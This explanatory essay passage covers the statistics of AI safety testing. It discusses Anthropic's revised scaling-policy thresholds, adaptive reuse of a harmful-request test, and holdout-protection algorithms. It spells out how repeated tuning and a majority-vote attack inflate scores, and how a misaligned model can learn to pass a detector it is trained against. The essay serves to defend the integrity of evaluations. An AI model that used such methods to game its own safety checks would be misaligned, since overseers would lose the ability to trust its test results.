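More data reduces this conflict. With 4,000 requests, the 95% rule allows about 177 harmful answers, or 4.4%, and a model with a true harmful-answer rate of 4% passes about nine times in ten.

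The rule must also specify how to calculate confidence. In the earlier case of 200 scenarios in five wordings each, the 95% rule allows only four failed scenarios, or 2%. A model that fails seven scenarios, a measured rate of 3.5%, passes if the developer counts 1,000 requests but fails if the developer counts 200 scenarios. Leaving this open gives the developer another forking path.

### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

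The thresholds in company safety policies mostly describe what a model can do, which leaves more room for interpretation than a percentage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has the best-documented history of revisions. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024 and instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

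Those are fair reasons, but the change meant that staff might already have the results when they decided what counted as adequate evidence. This was causing difficulty by 10 February 2026, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, and between April and July it revised two of the new thresholds.

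| Threshold | In 2025 | Since mid-2026 | Reason for the latest changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Fully automating entry-level research work; at a higher level, dramatically speeding up the growth of effective computing power | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation | Readers could take "doubling" in two ways (April); the policy did not settle the case of steady or slowing progress (July) |
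| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons | Standing in for a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | To track the threat of concern more closely (May) |

The February version of the research threshold referred to compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the progress itself, which is harder, because twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, so effective computing power grows ninefold. At double the pace, two such years fit into one, and effective computing power grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

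The July revision dealt with a subtler case. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while other sources of progress decline, so that overall progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

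It is hard to tell whether the weapons threshold became stricter or looser. The 2025 version, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, concerned help to state programmes. The new one concerns a smaller actor, such as a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, which should make it easier to cross. But the model now has to replace scarce expertise rather than just provide substantial help, which should make it harder. A model could plausibly cross either version without crossing the other. Anthropic's one-line reason doesn't address this, and a reader comparing a 2025 verdict with a 2026 one would need to know that the threshold had changed.

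The consequences of crossing a threshold also changed between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

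### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators showed AI progress accelerating by less than a factor of 2. METR, which also read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the research threshold.

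METR also thought that the public report understated the acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. The private version was also less certain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the private version as calling it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. "Less than 2" accurately described the central estimate but left out how close to 2 it was and how uncertain, which readers most needed to know. Zinner also reports, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

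METR's wider investigation, which ran until late October, shows how much such a figure depends on the analysis. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, though the true factor could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 (the 95% interval). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

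These choices can determine whether a real threshold counts as crossed. Anthropic's policy sets the factor at 2 and describes the baseline, but its definition doesn't specify an index, which models to include or a confidence level. The missing confidence level matters as much here as it did for the 1,000 requests. If the company had to show with 95% confidence that the factor was below 2, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 would fail. But a central estimate of 1.9 would fall just short of the threshold if it counts as crossed only when that estimate reaches 2.

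Informed people read the threshold differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and was giving a personal view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

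On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

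There is a good case for counting expectations, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already done, and a safety decision based on them will come late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Still, Anthropic used this discretion cautiously, to declare a threshold met, whereas the team with the 5.6% result was looking for a way to pass.

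### Changing a threshold that is wrong

One objection to fixing a pass mark in advance is that it may be wrong, and it is silly to keep to a number everyone knows is wrong. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required stronger safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to replicate and adapt autonomously. By October 2024 the company had concluded that the levels of ability it had first chosen did not call for such safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. If that judgement was right, keeping the old threshold would have directed effort at the wrong danger.

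I think the objection is correct, but it supports changing the rule for future models, not the verdict on this one.

The team with the 5.6% result can accept that the question about the locked car is a bad test item. It can then remove the 30 ambiguous requests, publish the reason, and use the new version for the next model. The current model still fails because it was tested on the old version, but the team can report the 4.7% beside the 5.6%.

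If waiting for the next model isn't practical, someone who hasn't seen the answers could review all 1,000 requests for ambiguity. That reviewer couldn't single out the requests that the model answered badly. Some bias would remain, because the team would commission the review only after a fail, giving only failing models a second chance. The team can avoid this by scheduling the review for every model.

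A developer who discovers that a pass mark is too lax can tighten it immediately, since this can't turn a fail into a pass. Loosening a mark calls for a delay and an outside opinion.

Anthropic does well on openness. Its policy requires it to publish each new version by the date it takes effect and to log the differences, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on both revised thresholds. In 2024 it also disclosed a lapse. It had replaced the autonomy tasks specified in its policy with others it considered better, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first.

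It is less clear whether the company decides without seeing the results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nothing in that procedure requires them to decide before seeing how the latest models have done. The July revision of the research threshold removed one way of crossing it. The revision took effect on the 8th, a week before the date for which the August report assessed Anthropic's models. This is not evidence of bad faith, since the stated reason is coherent and the company declared the revised threshold met four months later. But the timing leaves some doubt, which an earlier revision or a verdict under both wordings would have removed.

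OpenAI has tried writing down in advance the conditions for a change. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Because the condition depends on a competitor's conduct, a disappointing test result for OpenAI's own model can't trigger an adjustment, though commercial pressure might.

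Setting the pass mark without knowing the result is hardest for a quantity like the pace of research, which a company's staff watch every week. They already know the past year's figures, but they can choose the index, baseline period, set of models and confidence level before the next quarter's data arrive, and give a dated copy of these choices to an outside evaluator. If they later decide the index was a bad choice, the evaluator can calculate the result with both the original index and its replacement.

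## Why a frozen test still loses value when it is reused

A developer can freeze all six parts of the harmful-request test, register the pass rule, and still get a misleading pass by running the test many times. The developer learns a little from each score about how models behave on these 1,000 requests, and uses it to decide what to try next. After enough rounds, the candidate that passes may do well on these requests but no better than before on requests from real users.

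### The best of ten candidates

The simplest case involves no learning at all. Suppose a developer trains ten candidate models, each with a true harmful-answer rate of 6%, runs each one once on the frozen list, and releases the one with the lowest score. Each candidate has about a 10% chance of passing with at most 50 harmful answers. If the ten results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

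1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The lowest of the ten scores would average about 4.8%, although every candidate has a true rate of 6%. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes testing many candidates and reporting only the best as a well-known cause of overfitting to a holdout. If the developer chooses the ten candidates beforehand, this is easy to correct by lowering the limit from 50 harmful answers to 43, which brings the chance that any candidate passes back to about 11%.

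The 65% figure assumes that the ten candidates' results are independent, but they all answer the same requests and may share most of their training data. If they gave harmful answers to exactly the same requests, they would pass or fail together, and the chance would stay at 10%. For candidates from a single developer, the chance is probably somewhere between 10% and 65%.

### Planned tests and adaptive tests

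When the developer fixes the list of candidates in advance, two standard results limit the error, whether or not the candidates resemble each other. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, lies more than ε from its true value with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The union bound says that the chance of at least one error among several is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine the two: the chance that any of k planned scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk β and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

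ε = √(ln(2k/β)/(2n))

With 1,000 items and a 5% risk, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one test, 6.4 points for 100 tests and 9.4 points for a million. These margins are wide because Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for true rates near 50%, where sampling error is largest. They grow very slowly because k is inside a logarithm, so a developer with a fixed list of tests can run a great many of them with little loss of accuracy.

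Testing is adaptive when the choice of a candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. Blum and Hardt write this as

fₜ = A(f₁, R₁, …, fₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁)

where f₁ is the first candidate, R₁ is its score, and A is whatever rule the developer follows in choosing the next one. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to fₜ, because the items that measure it also helped to choose it. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) notes that a single change made in response to a holdout score is enough to create this dependence.

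Gelman and Loken's forking paths help explain how much this matters. A score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so a developer who would react differently to each one has 1,001 possible second candidates and about a million possible third ones. A union bound must cover every candidate the developer might have tested, and that number grows exponentially with the number of tests, k. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so the exponential growth cancels the logarithm. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the worst-case error on n items as proportional to √(log(k)/n) when the tests are planned in advance, but √(k/n) when each test can depend on earlier scores.

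### The majority-vote attack

That larger error is not just a weakness of the proof, because a simple attack produces it. Take a test of n yes-or-no questions whose correct answers were decided by coin flips. On new questions of this kind, every method is right half the time. Someone who sees only total scores can still climb the scoreboard in three steps:

1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random.
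2. Whenever a sheet scores below half, swap every yes and no on it, so that 48% becomes 52%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the k sheets, and submit the result as a final sheet.

A random sheet's score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 percentage points when n is 1,000. A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. After the swaps, the average sheet is therefore right on 1/2 + 0.4/√n of the questions, or 51.3% when n is 1,000.

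This small advantage adds up over many sheets. On any one question, the number of correct votes exceeds half of k by 0.4·k/√n on average, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.8·√(k/n), so the final sheet's expected score is

apparent accuracy ≈ Φ(0.8·√(k/n))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table gives the results for 1,000 questions.

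| Random sheets submitted | Margin for that many planned tests | Score of the final sheet | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 7.0 points | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 79% | 50% |

With 100 sheets, the final score is 10 points too high, while the planned margin is 6.4. With 400, it is 19 points too high, and the planned margin has barely changed. The random sheets stay within the margin because the attacker could have filled them all in before seeing any score; only the final sheet depends on the scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, stress that one round of adaptivity is enough to overfit badly.

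Simulations match the formula. Zheng (2015) ran the attack on 1,000 items in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, and the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt, who designed the Ladder scoreboard to resist such attacks, tried a version of the attack that discards low-scoring sheets instead of swapping their answers. Their scoreboard used 4,000 of 12,000 hidden labels, and the final sheet scored well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

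The attack would achieve nothing on the list of 1,000 harmful requests, because the right response to every one is to refuse. A model can score 0% there without the attack by refusing everything. The attack needs a test with hidden answers, such as a test of whether a filter blocks harmful requests and lets harmless ones through. Most items in such a test will still be easy. Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only the hard items when applying the theory to a real test.

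Suppose a filter handles 800 of 1,000 requests correctly and can only guess on the other 200, so its true error rate is 10%. If its developers know which 200 are hard, they can leave the other answers alone and run the attack on the hard ones, using 200 random sheets. They will then get about 79% of the hard ones right. The measured error rate falls to about 4.2%, below a 5% pass mark, but the filter still makes errors on 10% of new requests.

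Tests with more possible answers per question lose value more slowly when reused. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of runs needed to reach a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of equally plausible answers. Their best attack on ImageNet, a test with 50,000 images and 1,000 categories, gained only about 3% after 5,000 runs. A filter that either blocks or allows a request has two possible answers, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

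The final step of the attack combines the random answer sheets that scored slightly better than expected. This is close to what people do when they merge several promising changes into one candidate, although no honest team would fill in answer sheets at random. The attack shows how much this practice could inflate scores in a bad case, but not how much it usually does.

### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians knew a version of this problem long before machine-learning leaderboards existed. In 1983 David Freedman generated a table of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns. He treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as possible explanations, though none had any real connection to it. He then selected the columns that looked related to the outcome and fitted a new regression on the same data using only those. Standard tests showed significant relationships. Hardt gives an everyday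 example in which a researcher picks, from hundreds of foods, those that seem to go with high blood pressure, then uses the same patients to test whether those foods predict it.

The tests are misleading because their formulas assume that the analyst chose the columns without looking at the data. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009) measured the effect in a smaller version with 40 rows and 20 explanatory columns, repeated 10,000 times. For the columns that a common automatic procedure selected, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 42% of the time.

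Selection also exaggerates real effects. When Lukacs and colleagues included a variable with a true effect of 0.05, the procedure estimated the effect at 0.168 on average in the cases where it kept the variable, because it tended to keep the variable only when chance had made the effect look large. Similarly, a new system prompt that slightly reduces harmful answers is most likely to win approval on a run where chance makes it look better, so the measured improvement will often be larger than the real one.

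### The limits of cleverer scoring

The majority-vote attack works against a tester who reports exact scores. Two theorems limit what a tester can achieve by rounding the scores, adding random noise or answering in any other way. They concern a tester who holds n data points and answers questions about the population they were drawn from, such as what share of all harmful requests a filter would block. The answers must be close to the true values for the population, which is harder than being right about the sample.

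If the questions are fixed in advance, a tester with n test items can accurately answer a number of questions exponential in n. When each question can depend on earlier answers, *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient method can stay accurate for more than about n³ questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered that limit to about n². The limit can't fall much further, because Dwork and colleagues had already found an efficient method that can answer roughly n² questions by adding noise. If the tester reports exact scores, they can become misleading much sooner, after a number of questions proportional to n.

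Hardt and Ullman imagine an analyst who knows the whole population but not which n points the tester holds. The analyst asks about n² questions, built from codes that can trace a pirated film to the person who leaked it. If the answers are accurate, their pattern reveals one of the tester's points. The analyst excludes that point from later questions and starts again, which takes about n³ questions over n rounds. Once the analyst has identified nearly all the points, they can easily find a question that the tester will get badly wrong. Steinke and Ullman reduce this to about n² questions with a code that identifies the points one after another without restarting.

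Both proofs assume, as most cryptographers believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also need data with enough features that the number of possible data points far exceeds the sample size. Written requests easily meet that condition. With still more features, versions of both theorems hold even for a tester with unlimited computing power.

A developer can't use these theorems to calculate a safe number of runs. For 1,000 requests, n² is a million, but the theorems leave out constant factors and assume an adversary who knows the population and wants the tester to fail. They do rule out any scoring method that would keep a fixed set of items valid forever, whatever people do with the results.

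### Where developers query their own safety tests

Hardt's example of adaptive reuse outside competitions is a company that repeatedly uses one internal benchmark to test improvements before deploying them. Safety teams have many chances to do the same. They compare checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and keep the one that gives the fewest harmful answers. They tune refusals by adding training examples in the categories with the worst scores, then test again. They also adjust a filter's cutoff or reword the system prompt until the rate falls below 5%.

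These uses differ in how much a developer can learn from the test. Choosing among 20 checkpoints after training has ended is like choosing the best of ten candidates, because the list was complete before any of them was scored. Rewording a prompt after every score is adaptive, because each new wording can depend on the earlier scores. Developers learn much more from reading the harmful answers, because they can see which requests produced them and write a rule for each.

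Ordinary tuning could produce a false pass. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60 of the 1,000 requests, matching its true rate of 6%. A developer tries ten changes to the system prompt in turn, keeping each one only if the count of harmful answers falls. None of the changes affects the true rate, but each randomly raises or lowers the count on this list, with a standard deviation of three answers. Each attempt then lowers the count by 1.2 on average (3/√(2π)), and if the effects add up, ten attempts bring it down to about 48. The model passes, although its true rate is still 6%. In practice, later changes would undo some of the earlier chance reductions, so the developer might need a few more attempts.

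Reusing the test this way doesn't look like cheating, and each decision to keep a better-scoring prompt seems sensible. The problem is also hard to see from inside one team. Five engineers who each run 40 tests and share what worked have together made 200 adaptive queries, though each may consider 40 modest. An AI agent assigned to improve the prompt could make as many overnight. Tuning also carries over from one model to the next, because a team that starts with last year's prompt inherits any overfitting to the test from last year's work.

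A log of every run, including the abandoned ones, would at least show how heavily a developer has used the list. But it wouldn't allow a simple correction like the one for ten planned candidates, because the effect of 200 adaptive runs depends on what the developer did with the results.

### Training on a test and selecting with it

So far the developer has used the test only to choose between candidates. Training on the test is more direct, because an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to improve its results on the test items themselves. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that selection is different in kind from training, not just a slower form of it.

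Suppose a developer tests its models for misalignment, meaning goals the developer did not intend, and only 10% of its training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. If the developer trains against the test, the misaligned models will probably learn to pass without becoming aligned. A model that passes would then have about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as without the test.

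Now suppose the developer runs the test only after training, discards any model that fails, and tries another idea at random. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a sentence. The method works if the question is unexpected, but fails if a poster advertises the sentence and a prize for translating it, because people will look up the answer.

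The 50% stays the same however many models the developer discards, because some of the ideas work and each new attempt is as likely to produce an aligned model as the last. This doesn't contradict the best-of-ten calculation. There, every candidate had a true rate of 6%, so every pass was false.

MacDermott's conclusion follows if the developer draws ideas at random and accepts the first model that scores above a threshold. MacDermott acknowledges that real developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next and usually want the highest score they can get, but thinks that selection still involves a lot of random trial and error and that overfitting is a much smaller problem in selection than in training. That is plausible, because a score out of 1,000 conveys at most about ten bits, whereas training on the items can use every answer at every step. But the majority-vote attack never trains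 on an item either, and it combines coin-flip answers to reach a score of 69% after 400 tests. How much information about the test leaks through selection depends on how many scores the developer sees and how closely the next candidate follows from them.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the advice never to train on such a test. It uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

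odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned one passes)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or 50%. Training on the test may reduce the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1, so that passing gives no evidence of alignment, but it may also raise the prior odds of 1/9. If the share of aligned models rose from 10% to 60%, a passing model would then be aligned 60% of the time, up from 50%. The developer would have a better model but couldn't use this test to show it.

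This applies to the harmful requests too, since training a model to refuse them may well make it more cautious in general. The usual split into training, validation and test data lets a developer get that benefit without giving up the measurement, as long as near-copies of a request go into the same set.

MacDermott's example is also weak because it assumes that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. One reader of the post objected that ideas probably succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy or hard in general. The reply added that each failure should then lower the developer's estimate of the remaining ideas' chances.

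The effect can be large. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, so that half of all ideas work, or hard, so that none do. With the same test as before, a model that passes on the first attempt has a 75% chance of being aligned. If nine models fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has only about a 2% chance, because nine failures are strong evidence that alignment is hard and the pass is false. A regulator who sees only the passing result can't tell these cases apart, so a developer should report how many candidates failed first.

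## The reusable holdout: limiting what each result reveals

A developer who sees the exact score after every run can tune a model to the 1,000 harmful requests without training on them. To prevent this, a gatekeeper, such as a separate team or an outside tester, can hold the requests, run each candidate model on them, and report only part of the result. If each report reveals very little about these particular requests, the developer can't fit a model to them, and the gatekeeper can use the same list many times, which makes it a reusable holdout.

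### Noise and differential privacy

One way to reveal less is to add random noise to each score. Differential privacy, a standard for hiding any one person's data in a database, gives a way to measure how much noise is enough. Dwork and colleagues use it to prevent overfitting. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one item, and any set O of possible outputs,

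P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ

When ε is small and δ is zero, swapping one item for another barely changes the probability of any output.

Swapping one of the 1,000 requests can change the harmful-answer rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the gatekeeper adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1 point, then ε is 0.1/1 = 0.1. The Laplace distribution used here is symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero. Since exp(0.1) is about 1.105, the swap can make any reported score at most about 10.5% more likely.

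This prevents overfitting because replacing one request with a new one would barely change the probability of any given report, so the developer would probably have chosen the same model. That model can't do much better on the old request than on the new one. If its true harmful-answer rate is 6%, its rate on the 1,000 requests will average at least 6%/1.105, or 5.4%.

The developer can't undo this protection by analysing the reports, because anything computed from a private output is also private. But ε adds up across reports. Ten such reports have a combined ε of up to 1, and exp(1) is about 2.7, so the 6% model could then average as little as 2.2% on the test. Ten times as much noise would restore the original protection, but a score with 10 points of noise is useless near a 5% pass mark.

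### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, makes the noise go further by revealing a holdout score only when the developer seems to have overfitted. It needs a training set, which the developer can use freely, and a holdout, which only the gatekeeper sees. For the harmful-request test, the developer could have 1,000 development requests and the gatekeeper another 1,000 of the same kind. The gatekeeper chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, then handles each candidate as follows:

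1. Compute the harmful-answer rate on both sets.
2. Add random noise to the threshold.
3. If the two rates differ by no more than the noisy threshold, return the rate on the development set. The developer could already calculate this, so the only news is that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout rate plus noise, and deduct one unit from the budget.
5. Once the budget reaches zero, refuse all further queries.

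The threshold noise has one part that changes with every query (scale 4σ) and one that changes only when the gatekeeper uses a unit of budget (scale 2σ). The noise on a returned holdout rate has scale σ. The paper's introduction describes step 4 as returning the training average, but the algorithm and the proof use the holdout average.

With a threshold of 2 points, a candidate that scores 3.0% on the development set and 3.8% on the holdout would normally get the answer 3.0%. If the developer then trains on the development requests, and the rate falls to 0.5% on the development set but is 5.8% on the holdout, the answer will be something like 5.7%, and a budget of ten will fall to nine.

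Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random data, in an experiment modelled on Freedman's. They gave an analyst 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a label unrelated to any of them. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% accuracy on the ordinary holdout, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. When the analyst consulted the holdout only through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared. In a second version, 20 attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

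The experiment used a threshold of 4 points, which would be too loose for the harmful-request test. For a model with rates of 1.5% on the development set and 5.2% on the holdout, the gatekeeper would report 1.5%, and the model would pass comfortably. But a tight threshold wastes budget on false alarms. For a model with a true rate of 5%, sampling error alone makes the two measured rates differ by more than 1 point about 30% of the time, and by more than 2 points about 4% of the time. The gatekeeper can halve these false alarms by using a one-sided test that reacts only when the holdout rate is the worse of the two.

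### What the guarantee costs

The main theorem on Thresholdout covers a developer who makes m queries, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. It promises that

P[for some query i, Zᵢ < B and |aᵢ − pᵢ| ≥ τ] ≤ β

Here aᵢ is Thresholdout's answer to query i, pᵢ is the true rate, τ is the largest allowed error, and β is the allowed probability of failure. Zᵢ is the number of queries, up to and including i, for which the training average was more than τ/2 from the true rate. In other words, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true rate until the developer has overfitted B times.

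The theorem sets T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96·ln(4m/β)). With those settings, it is enough for the number of independent holdout items, n, to satisfy

n ≥ 1,536 · B · ln(4m/β)/τ²

The proof divides the permitted error, τ, into three parts. If τ is 5 points, the threshold accounts for 3.75, the threshold noise for up to 0.625, and the gap between the holdout and the truth for up to 0.625. Keeping the noise this small requires a very small σ, and so little noise can hide any one item's effect only if the holdout is enormous.

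For 1,000 queries, 5-point accuracy, 95% confidence and a budget B of ten, the formula requires about 69.4 million items. Under the theorem's alternative condition, the required number of items grows with the square root of B, but the constants are larger, and here it would require 3.5 billion.

By comparison, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,120 items if the developer chooses all 1,000 candidates in advance. A gatekeeper who used a new list of 2,120 items for every query would need 2.1 million in total, about a thirtieth of what the theorem requires.

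Such guarantees often have this problem. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) found that the proven bounds for noisy answers beat splitting the data only when both the dataset and the number of queries are large. When they tested Thresholdout on 5,000 items with the most damaging queries they could find, the error was far below the proven limit, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. Much of the 69.4 million therefore probably comes from the proof rather than the algorithm, which fits the success of the experiment with 10,000 items. But a developer who uses the looser settings is relying on experiments, without a proven guarantee.

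Rogers and colleagues propose a successor, Guess and Check. The developer submits an estimate with a margin of error, and the gatekeeper confirms it if it is close enough to the holdout result. Each guess slightly widens the margins required for later guesses, and a failed guess widens them further. When the guesses were good, the guarantees were orders of magnitude better than the best worst-case bounds.

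### Yes-or-no answers

In SparseValidate, the second method by Dwork and colleagues, the developer asks yes-or-no questions about the holdout and never receives a score. For example, the developer might ask whether a candidate's harmful-answer rate is at least 2 points higher on the holdout than on the development set. The gatekeeper answers up to m questions but stops after answering "yes" B times.

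This works because it leaves few possible sequences of answers. The developer's next candidate depends on the holdout only through the answers already given, so the gatekeeper can count the possible sequences and treat the candidates they lead to as a list fixed in advance. If any one fixed candidate has at most a probability βᵢ of giving a misleading result, the candidate the developer actually tests has at most a probability ℓᵢ·βᵢ of doing so, where ℓᵢ is the number of possible sequences and is at most mᴮ.

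With 1,000 questions and ten permitted yeses, there are about 2.7 × 10²³ possible histories. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of that number, so about 12,900 items are enough to keep every candidate's holdout rate within 5 points of its true rate with 95% confidence. This is roughly six times the requirement for planned tests and less than a five-thousandth of the requirement for Thresholdout.

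The method needs an even smaller correction if the gatekeeper says only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. The developer can then reach the twentieth attempt only by failing nineteen times, so the twenty candidates are in effect a fixed list. The simple correction for planned tests works again, even though the developer reacts to every failure. The gatekeeper divides the 5% risk by the number of attempts and lowers the limit on harmful answers accordingly. The limits below keep the chance of ever passing a model whose true rate of harmful answers is 5% or more to at most 5%.

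| Attempts allowed | Most harmful answers for a pass | Chance that a 2% model passes on one attempt | Chance that a 3% model passes on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 10 | 32 | 99.6% | 69% |
| 20 | 31 | 99% | 62% |
| 200 | 27 | 95% | 33% |

The five engineers with 40 tests each could therefore run all 200, provided that they use the same limit of 27 harmful answers and learn only whether each candidate passes or fails. The drawbacks are that good models fail more often and that a developer can't see from the result whether a failed candidate gave 28 harmful answers or 280, though the development requests can supply that information.

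Many teams will want to keep using the list after the first pass, when they update the released model. Medical regulators face the same problem, because manufacturers want to update approved software and new patient data are scarce. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), written partly by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, studies a gatekeeper who only approves or rejects each update. Ten successive updates can lead to 1,023 different tests, depending on the earlier verdicts. Dividing the 5% risk equally among them leaves about 0.005% for each, and many good updates would fail.

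Feng and colleagues instead pass a test's share of the risk on to later tests whenever the gatekeeper approves an update. A manufacturer who is sure of every update could assign the full 5% to the first test and carry it forward after each approval, but one rejection would leave nothing for the rest. Their other methods make use of the fact that successive versions of an algorithm tend to make the same mistakes. In their tests, these methods kept wrongful approvals under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods did. Gossmann, one of Feng's colleagues, had worked on an earlier adaptation of Thresholdout for measuring how well a classifier separates two groups, but Rogers and colleagues describe the datasets it needs as "unrealistically large".

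AI agents that improve themselves raise the same problem at higher speed. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, present REUSE, which tells the agent only which change, if any, it has accepted. It divides the risk α over all possible histories. If the agent proposes K changes per round, each comparison in round t after p acceptances gets

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹]

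where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. Suppose a tenth candidate comes up after nine rejections, with one candidate per round, and that it and the current model behave differently on 20 requests. A single ordinary test at the 5% level would require the candidate to be the safer one on 15 of those 20. REUSE would require 18, if nearly all of δ goes to this comparison.

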